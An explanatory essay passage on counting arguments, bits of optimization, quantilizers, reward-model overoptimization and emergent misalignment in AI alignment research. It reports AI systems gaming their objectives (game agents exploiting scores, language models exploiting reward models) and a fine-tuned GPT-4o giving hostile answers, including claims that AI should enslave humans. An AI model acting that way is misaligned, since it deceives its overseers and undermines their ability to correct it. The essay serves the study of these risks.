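Byrnes's argument assumes that the AI can scheme and that it has something like a slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything. He accepted that without scheming, counting goals provides negligible evidence. Belrose and Pope had already questioned the second assumption. They thought a network that could pursue any goal equally well would take a lot of resources to build, because it would have to learn a great deal that was useless for its training tasks.

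They also imagined a hospital program that generates N plans and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argued that raising N would produce plans that exploit the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never performing surgery, rather than plans to blackmail the administrators. This is a fair argument against expecting scheming, but a hospital that never performs surgery is still a bad outcome, and one that extremal Goodhart predicts.

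Another participant in the later discussion said that the argument always needs some way of weighting goals, and that AIs care about something other than human values under every reasonable weighting. The critic asked why that reasoning doesn't also rule out things networks already do, such as language models following instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't include. The critic was right that training often gives people what they wanted, but those successes don't show that it will do so for goals whose effects nobody can check until an AI is very powerful.

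### Chords, legs and reachable minds

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post of May 2026, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a triangle with equal sides is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is picked at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how it is picked. Choosing its two ends at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random within the circle gives 1/4. Getting a chord longer than a side therefore measures 1.58, 1 or 2 bits, and specifying that the chord is "random" doesn't settle which is correct.

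A defender replied that one can be unsure how to describe the space of goals and still notice that friendly goals are rare under almost any description. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, since "almost any description" again treats all descriptions as equally likely. The defender also argued, more concretely, that of all the possible weight settings that would make an immense neural network superintelligent, surely only a vanishing fraction would make it friendly, and that making friendly settings common would require a lot of specific information.

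The author accepted that as a more reasonable starting point and answered with an analogy. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs. Most would produce blobs of thinking tissue. Yet selection came to favour legs without much difficulty. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that favours "don't kill us" in the same way. The author still thought counting arguments offer some evidence, but less the further they are from how people train AI. That is reasonable for a starting guess, but a single fact about the training process can outweigh the original count, however many bits it gives.

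*Counting Arguments and AI* (SE Gyges, 2026) compares the small-target argument to the creationist argument about proteins. Both count the possibilities in a huge space and then reason as if one were drawn at random. But developers start from systems they already have and train them on data that people produced, so the relevant minds are the ones they can reach from there. Gyges accepts that some of those minds could be dangerous, and that a goal can concern humans and still be bad for them.

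Gyges also claims that counting is, and always has been, the core of the case made by Yudkowsky's institute. That goes too far, since Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from how gradient descent works. Gyges notes in a footnote that the no-free-lunch theorems fail under the Solomonoff prior. Their failure helps explain why learning works, but it doesn't make good goals common.

### What one bit of observation can unlock

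Yudkowsky said that the good outcome disappears when the "targeting information" does. Wentworth's question, "How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?", is related to how much of that information a good outcome requires.

If optimization means reducing entropy, Touchette and Lloyd's theorem in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* limits the gain over a blind controller to one bit. Wentworth instead measured optimization by how much an observer could learn about an agent's randomly assigned goal from the outcome, and by that measure there is no limit.

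Suppose a 50-bit password gives control of a million switches. Someone who guesses the password controls about a billionth of a bit on average, while someone who knows it controls a million bits. This difference is compatible with the theorem because the theorem compares the controller with the best a blind controller could do from *any* starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same.

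In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) modeled the world as a string of bits that changes by reversible rules, and asked what else the person with the password must know. A password works only if the rules contain a lock, and the person must know the rules too. Written out in full, the rules take more bits than the person gains control of. But regular rules can be compressed. In a world of four million bits, a rule that swaps two blocks of a million bits takes 88 million bits to write out step by step, but only about 108 bits to write as a loop.

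The rarity of good futures therefore doesn't determine how much information an AI's makers have to add. If a system could pursue either of two goals, and one leads to a good future, choosing correctly takes 1 bit, however rare that future is among arrangements of atoms. As a commenter pointed out, building a system that could pursue either goal takes a great deal of optimization, but the makers need not have done all of it. Much of the information could come from human writing, which reflects evolution and history.

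Information also has to affect what the system does. In the guessing game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a player who sees all five digits and always enters the opposite string has 5 bits of information and removes no entropy. An AI could likewise know exactly what people value and pursue something else.

### Estimates of the region's size

Nobody in this debate has measured what share of possible futures is good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves the share of safe outcomes as a variable. The defender in the 2026 discussion put the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, rising to about 20% after the network learns from human text and perhaps 50% after further training, but described the figures as the first that came to mind. On those numbers, training supplies about 33,000 bits, and the original rarity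 is almost no guide to the final chance.

Keefe and Szostak could estimate the share of proteins that bind ATP because they had a physical mixture to sample and a test for success. Neither exists for possible futures. Even if both existed, sampling could not show that good futures are extremely rare. If none of a million random futures were good, one could be 95% confident only that the share was below about three in a million, which makes the target at least about 18 bits. Showing by sampling that good futures are a 100-bit target would take about 4 × 10³⁰ samples.

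Calculating the share from physics would be no easier. A pleasant afternoon stays pleasant if the air molecules in the room trade places, so good futures include an enormous number of arrangements of atoms. The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of all possible arrangements minus the logarithm of the number of good ones. If each logarithm is around 10³⁰, an error of one part in a billion in either changes the answer by about 10²¹ bits.

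## Counting bits from ordinary or trained behaviour instead of from chance

The baseline for counting bits can be what people ordinarily do, which anyone can observe, or what a trained AI ordinarily produces, which researchers can sample. The bits then measure how far a process departs from ordinary behaviour. Nobody can draw possible futures at random to see how many are good. Changing the baseline can also change the size of a target enormously, because a result that almost no arrangement of atoms would give may be one that a fire brigade achieves every week.

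### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a stated outcome occurs. Someone who sets it for heads and tosses a coin will see heads. The pump doesn't break any laws of physics, and if the outcome is too unlikely, the time machine fails before the outcome happens.

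The pump keeps only the futures in which the wish comes true, so a wish with a baseline probability of p takes −log₂ p bits. The machine's reliability limits how many bits it can provide. If it breaks down one time in a billion, it can't reliably grant wishes that take more than about 30 bits, because the resets would be more likely to end with a breakdown than with the wish coming true.

The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the pump multiplies the baseline odds of two outcomes by the ratio of their chances of escaping a reset. Yudkowsky's other example is a machine that pays out money, where the chance of a reset is 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The larger sum is ten times as likely to escape a reset. But if the machine would ordinarily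 pay $10 a thousand times as often as $100, $10 is still a hundred times as likely as $100 with the pump.

In Yudkowsky's story, a man in a wheelchair wants the pump to get his mother out of a burning building. He shows it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe with such a device, and that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality". In May 2024 he added a note that the post is about the algorithmic complexity, or description length, of human values. His concern was what people have to get a superintelligence to want, and he never meant that it would fail to understand them.

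### Rescues and explosions

Thomas Kwa objected in a later comment that firefighters get people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions do, so the pump will usually produce a rescue unless its settings strongly favour an explosion. He thinks only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe.

Suppose firefighters would bring the mother out within 20 minutes in one future out of ten, and an explosion would throw her out in one out of 100,000. A wish for her to be outside within 20 minutes takes 3.3 bits, and only about one granted wish in 10,000 involves an explosion. But if the man wishes for her to be 100 metres away within five seconds, the wish takes at least 16.6 bits, and an explosion is almost the only way to grant it, because no firefighter can move her that fast.

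Kwa added that even a 99% chance of a reset wouldn't blow up the building unless it was already likely to explode. The arithmetic supports this, because if no future has more than a 99% chance of a reset, at least 1% of futures avoid one, and the pump can't make any event more than 100 times as likely. An explosion with a baseline probability of one in 100,000 stays below one in 1,000. But the wish in the story has no stated limit like this. If the chance of avoiding a reset rises steeply enough with distance, the distance gained from an explosion can outweigh its rarity.

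The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain when pressed. In the story, a burning beam flattens the man before he can reach it. By Kwa's reasoning, the button should still help. If the man could press it after 99 explosions out of 100, it would make explosions about 100 times rarer relative to rescues. In the remaining explosions, something like a falling beam would have stopped him. Yudkowsky's story describes one such case but doesn't show how often they would occur.

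One reader replied that the post was about genies that actively look for loopholes, since it refers to a project for wording wishes that no malicious genie could twist. Kwa answered that the pump has no mind and so can't be malicious. The reader conceded this but objected that the pump draws from the futures physics allows from that exact moment, not from those a bystander thinks likely. Over five minutes, the allowed futures may hardly differ from one another. If no fire engine is on its way, random quantum events will almost never produce one. The reader guessed that the pump would then find a future that required moving very little matter, perhaps by heating one spot just enough to start a chain reaction and blow up the building.

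Others thought that such tiny disturbances would more easily corrupt the pump's sensors, or tip a decision in the brain of a firefighter or the mother. Nobody could calculate which was most likely. One participant said the fault would then lie, regardless of the wish, in drawing from a bizarre, inhuman distribution, but someone replied that physics itself is such a distribution.

Kwa was right that the danger of a wish depends on the baseline, but the reader was right that ordinary frequencies need not be the pump's baseline. Both points count against Yudkowsky's claim that a safe wish must contain an entire morality. If the baseline is mostly competent rescues, a short wish can be safe because the firefighters already know the mother should come out alive.

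### Quantilizers

Kwa thought Yudkowsky had gone wrong because he wrote before anyone knew about quantilizers. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted baseline by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The baseline might be the actions available to a person, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the baseline. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions in the baseline.

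Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof that limits the harm. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q leaves only q of the probability, so the quantilizer scales up what remains by 1/q to make it add up to 1. If D(a) is the baseline probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by the harm the action does, which can't be negative, and adding up over all actions gives

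expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

Drawing from the top 10% can thus increase expected harm at most tenfold, and drawing from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, gives these figures. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. According to MIRI, quantilizing is also the best of the strategies that limit harm in this way.

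An action from the top fraction q of the baseline scores at least log₂(1/q) bits. If the baseline is continuous and has no ties, the average score is 1.44 bits above that minimum. Suppose one in a million baseline actions causes a disaster.

| Fraction q | Minimum score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
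| 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | certain |

Each extra bit doubles the highest possible chance of disaster. In the last row, the disastrous actions may be exactly the ones the quantilizer ranks highest, so the proof no longer offers protection. The proof never covers actions outside the baseline, which a quantilizer never takes but a maximizer might take with certainty.

MIRI mentions the objection that an agent that accepts any result above some threshold might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would reliably clear the threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if people rarely build maximizers, because it can raise the probability of an action by at most a factor of 1/q.

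Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer draws from the top tenth at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely as in the baseline. Drawing once from the top tenth of complete ten-step plans makes the sequence at most ten times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

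Carey split an action's true value into the score the agent can see and a hidden part that its designers left out. He found that the guarantee also needs a ceiling on how good the hidden part can be. Suppose half the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, so the baseline looks safe. But a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might select exactly the harmful half, for an average hidden harm of 1,000. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate the baseline.

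He tested the method on three games, using recordings of people playing as the baseline. In each game, agents trained only to maximize their score exploited it. In the first, a car had to get over a hill, but the score rewarded being far to the right, so the car stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning, so the robot leaned forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, an unwanted trick that the score allowed.

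Quantilizers beat these maximizers on true performance in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of the recordings also did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that the agent draws from the exact baseline, but Carey's agents had to learn it from a limited number of recordings.

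A very accurate baseline has the opposite problem. If a model can predict with near certainty what a particular person will do, almost all the probability falls on one action, and drawing from the top 10% will usually return that same action. A useful baseline has to include things the person might have done but didn't, so someone has to decide which of those to include.

### How softer optimization enlarges the target

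LessWrong collects proposals like Taylor's under *Mild Optimization*. In one from January 2023, Jeremy Gillen argued that softer optimization enlarges the target, so an agent's goals can be less accurate and still lead to acceptable results. He proposed measuring how reliable the agent's scoring is over the baseline and using that to set how hard the agent optimizes.

Suppose scores in the baseline are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a score differs from the action's true value by an average of ε points. The top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q. By the same proof as before, the average error there is at most ε/q. The quantilizer's average true value is therefore at least

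100 − 50q − ε/q

For an average error of 2 points, the guarantee is highest at q = 0.2, at 80 points. Plain imitation guarantees 48. At q = 0.01, the guarantee falls to −100.5 because the possible errors outweigh the gain. If the average error falls to 0.5 points, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 90 points and uses one more bit of optimization than q = 0.2.

A maximizer needs a score that is accurate for every action it might choose, but a quantilizer can work with one that is accurate on average. If a score is perfect except for one action in 10,000, which it overrates by 20,000 points, its average error is 2 points. A maximizer will choose that action whenever it can, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.2 will choose it at most once in 2,000 decisions.

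This answers part of the fragility argument, since a small error need not ruin everything if the agent never searches hard enough to find the worst case. But the limit also makes the agent less capable, and Gillen acknowledged that this would tempt people to bypass it. He also acknowledged that using a lot of optimization power would require great certainty about human values, and worried that such an agent might build a maximizer as its successor. His method offers little protection in situations the baseline doesn't contain.

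### The best of a thousand

An easy way to optimize from a baseline is to draw n samples and keep the best. The result is one of n ordinary draws, so its expected harm is at most n times the baseline's.

The share of the baseline at least as good as the best sample behaves like the smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. From this one can calculate the average optimization power:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 bits

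The KL divergence from the baseline is instead

(ln n − (n − 1)/n) / ln 2 bits

AI researchers use the same formula without dividing by ln 2, which gives the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Samples | Average optimization power | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 4.2 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 60,000 | 16.7 bits | 14.4 bits |

For 1,000 samples, optimization power exceeds KL divergence by 2.3 bits. Of these, 1.44 are already present with a single random draw, which scores 1.44 bits but has a KL divergence of zero. The rest comes from luck, because optimization power measures how rare the result is, while KL divergence measures how much more likely the method made it. Occasionally the best of 1,000 samples is in the top millionth of the baseline, which scores 20 bits. But drawing 1,000 samples made such a result only about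 1,000 times as likely, so it counts for only about 10 bits in the KL divergence.

KL divergence also gives a much weaker guarantee than quantilizing. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster to 10%, while keeping the other outcomes in proportion, moves the distribution by only 2.5 bits. A quantilizer that moves it by 2.5 bits can make the disaster at most about six times as likely. KL divergence is an average, so a large change to something that happens only a tenth of the time adds little to it.

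### Reward overoptimization

Developers commonly train chat models by asking people which of two responses they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers then optimize the chat model to score well on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, the responses may eventually get worse as their scores rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from the GPT-3 family that are now out of date.

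Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

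The gold score rose at first and later fell. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

- Keeping the best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model after trial and error: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization undermines it. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. A gain that peaked at 3 bits would be gone at 12. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

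Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If quality and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any increase in the reward model's score is real improvement, however high the score rises. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary responses that longer is better, and keep giving longer responses higher scores after extra length stops helping.

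Larger reward models gave better results and less overoptimization. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits its reward model sooner, but it comes from only two model sizes.

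Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than sampling for the same improvement. Some changes to a language model move its distribution a long way without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. They also doubted that their curves would hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

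### How much optimization the data can support

Some later methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods also overoptimize. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's response to the human-written one in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

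The remaining question was how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answered it for a simple mathematical case, in which the true quality of responses follows a bell curve. With a KL divergence of K nats and M comparisons, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

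√min(K, log M)

The KL part of the limit caps the improvement at √(2K) standard deviations. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples uses 5.9 nats, which gives a limit of 3.44 standard deviations. For a bell curve, the best of 1,000 draws is actually about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. Doubling the maximum improvement takes four times as many nats.

Because of the log M term, doubling the number of comparisons supports about one more bit of KL divergence. Beyond the supported divergence, the limit on the gain no longer rises with K, and the model risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Gillen similarly argues that better knowledge of what people want makes harder optimization worthwhile, but here that knowledge grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

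In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each smaller model, they looked for the number of samples that gave the best true score. This peak score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to the square root to tell which is right from that model alone. The square root fit better for the larger models when the comparisons contained no errors.

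The pattern also held, though less tightly, when about a third of the comparisons were wrong. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which cautious scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced overoptimization. They haven't yet tested their formula with human judges or by retraining the language model. They only selected or reweighted responses the model had already produced.

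### A language model as the baseline

These experiments count bits from a language model's usual behaviour, where good responses are a much larger share of the outputs than they would be by chance. Someone typing 1,000 characters at random on a keyboard with 27 keys has one chance in 2⁴⁷⁵⁵ of producing a particular page of text. Many pages would answer a given question well, but random typing will still practically never produce one. But if one in ten of a pretrained model's responses is good, always giving a good response takes only 3.3 more bits, because training on human text has already supplied nearly all the rest.

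*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a generative model as a trusted baseline. One could ask it to describe how a good person would carry out a task, sample many answers and return the best. According to the post, this is expensive for what it achieves, because each additional bit doubles the number of samples, and the money might be better spent on a bigger model.

The baseline may also be less trustworthy than it looks. A request for a good person's plan might return the plan of someone who only thinks he is good. Asking for an exceptionally capable person, or selecting harder, makes the model more likely to imitate somebody dangerous, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. A commenter thought this mattered more than the statistical trade-off. The proof shows that harm grows at most in proportion to 1/q, but if the pretrained model often produces harmful plans,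 even a small multiple of that rate is too much.

The number of bits by which training moves a model's responses differs from the amount of information people supply. Each comparison supplies at most 1 bit, so the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used contained at most 90,000 bits. Their language model had 1.2 billion parameters, which would take about 19 billion bits to store at 16 bits each. The roughly 2,000 comparisons needed to get a reward model clearly above chance contained at most about 2,000 bits. These figures leave out what the language model had already learned from human-written examples and other text.

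Reinforcement learning can supply even less per attempt. An attempt that passes or fails gives at most 1 bit about the task, and that much only if both results are equally likely. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each attempt gives about 0.01 bits on average. So when this training quickly produces useful behaviour, most of the information about how to behave must already have been in the model.

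### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of training can also make a model's behaviour worse. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The examples didn't mention ethics or AI's relationship to people, but the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and the answers included claims that AI should enslave humans.

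In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Training on the same kind of code didn't make the model broadly hostile in this case. So the model in the main experiment had apparently learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly write bad code, and not just how to write it.

This is evidence against the view that good behaviour must be specified one value at a time. The model seems to have acquired many kinds of bad behaviour together, and presumably it can acquire many kinds of good behaviour together as well. But it also makes it less reassuring that a pretrained model needs little training to behave well, because a similarly small amount of further training may be enough to select some other behaviour.

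A low average KL divergence wouldn't rule out such a change. Suppose training makes a model do something that previously had a probability of 2^-100 (100 bits), but only in response to one prompt in a million. This adds only 0.0001 bits to the average over all prompts. Two models with different goals can have a divergence of zero if both have reasons to respond identically to everything their developers ask.

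A good record under ordinary use doesn't show what would happen under much stronger optimization. A million random tests with no harmful responses would still be consistent with a harm rate of about three in a million. Choosing the best of 1,024 responses could raise that rate to about three in a thousand. For the best of a million, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the tests no longer rule out any rate of harm.
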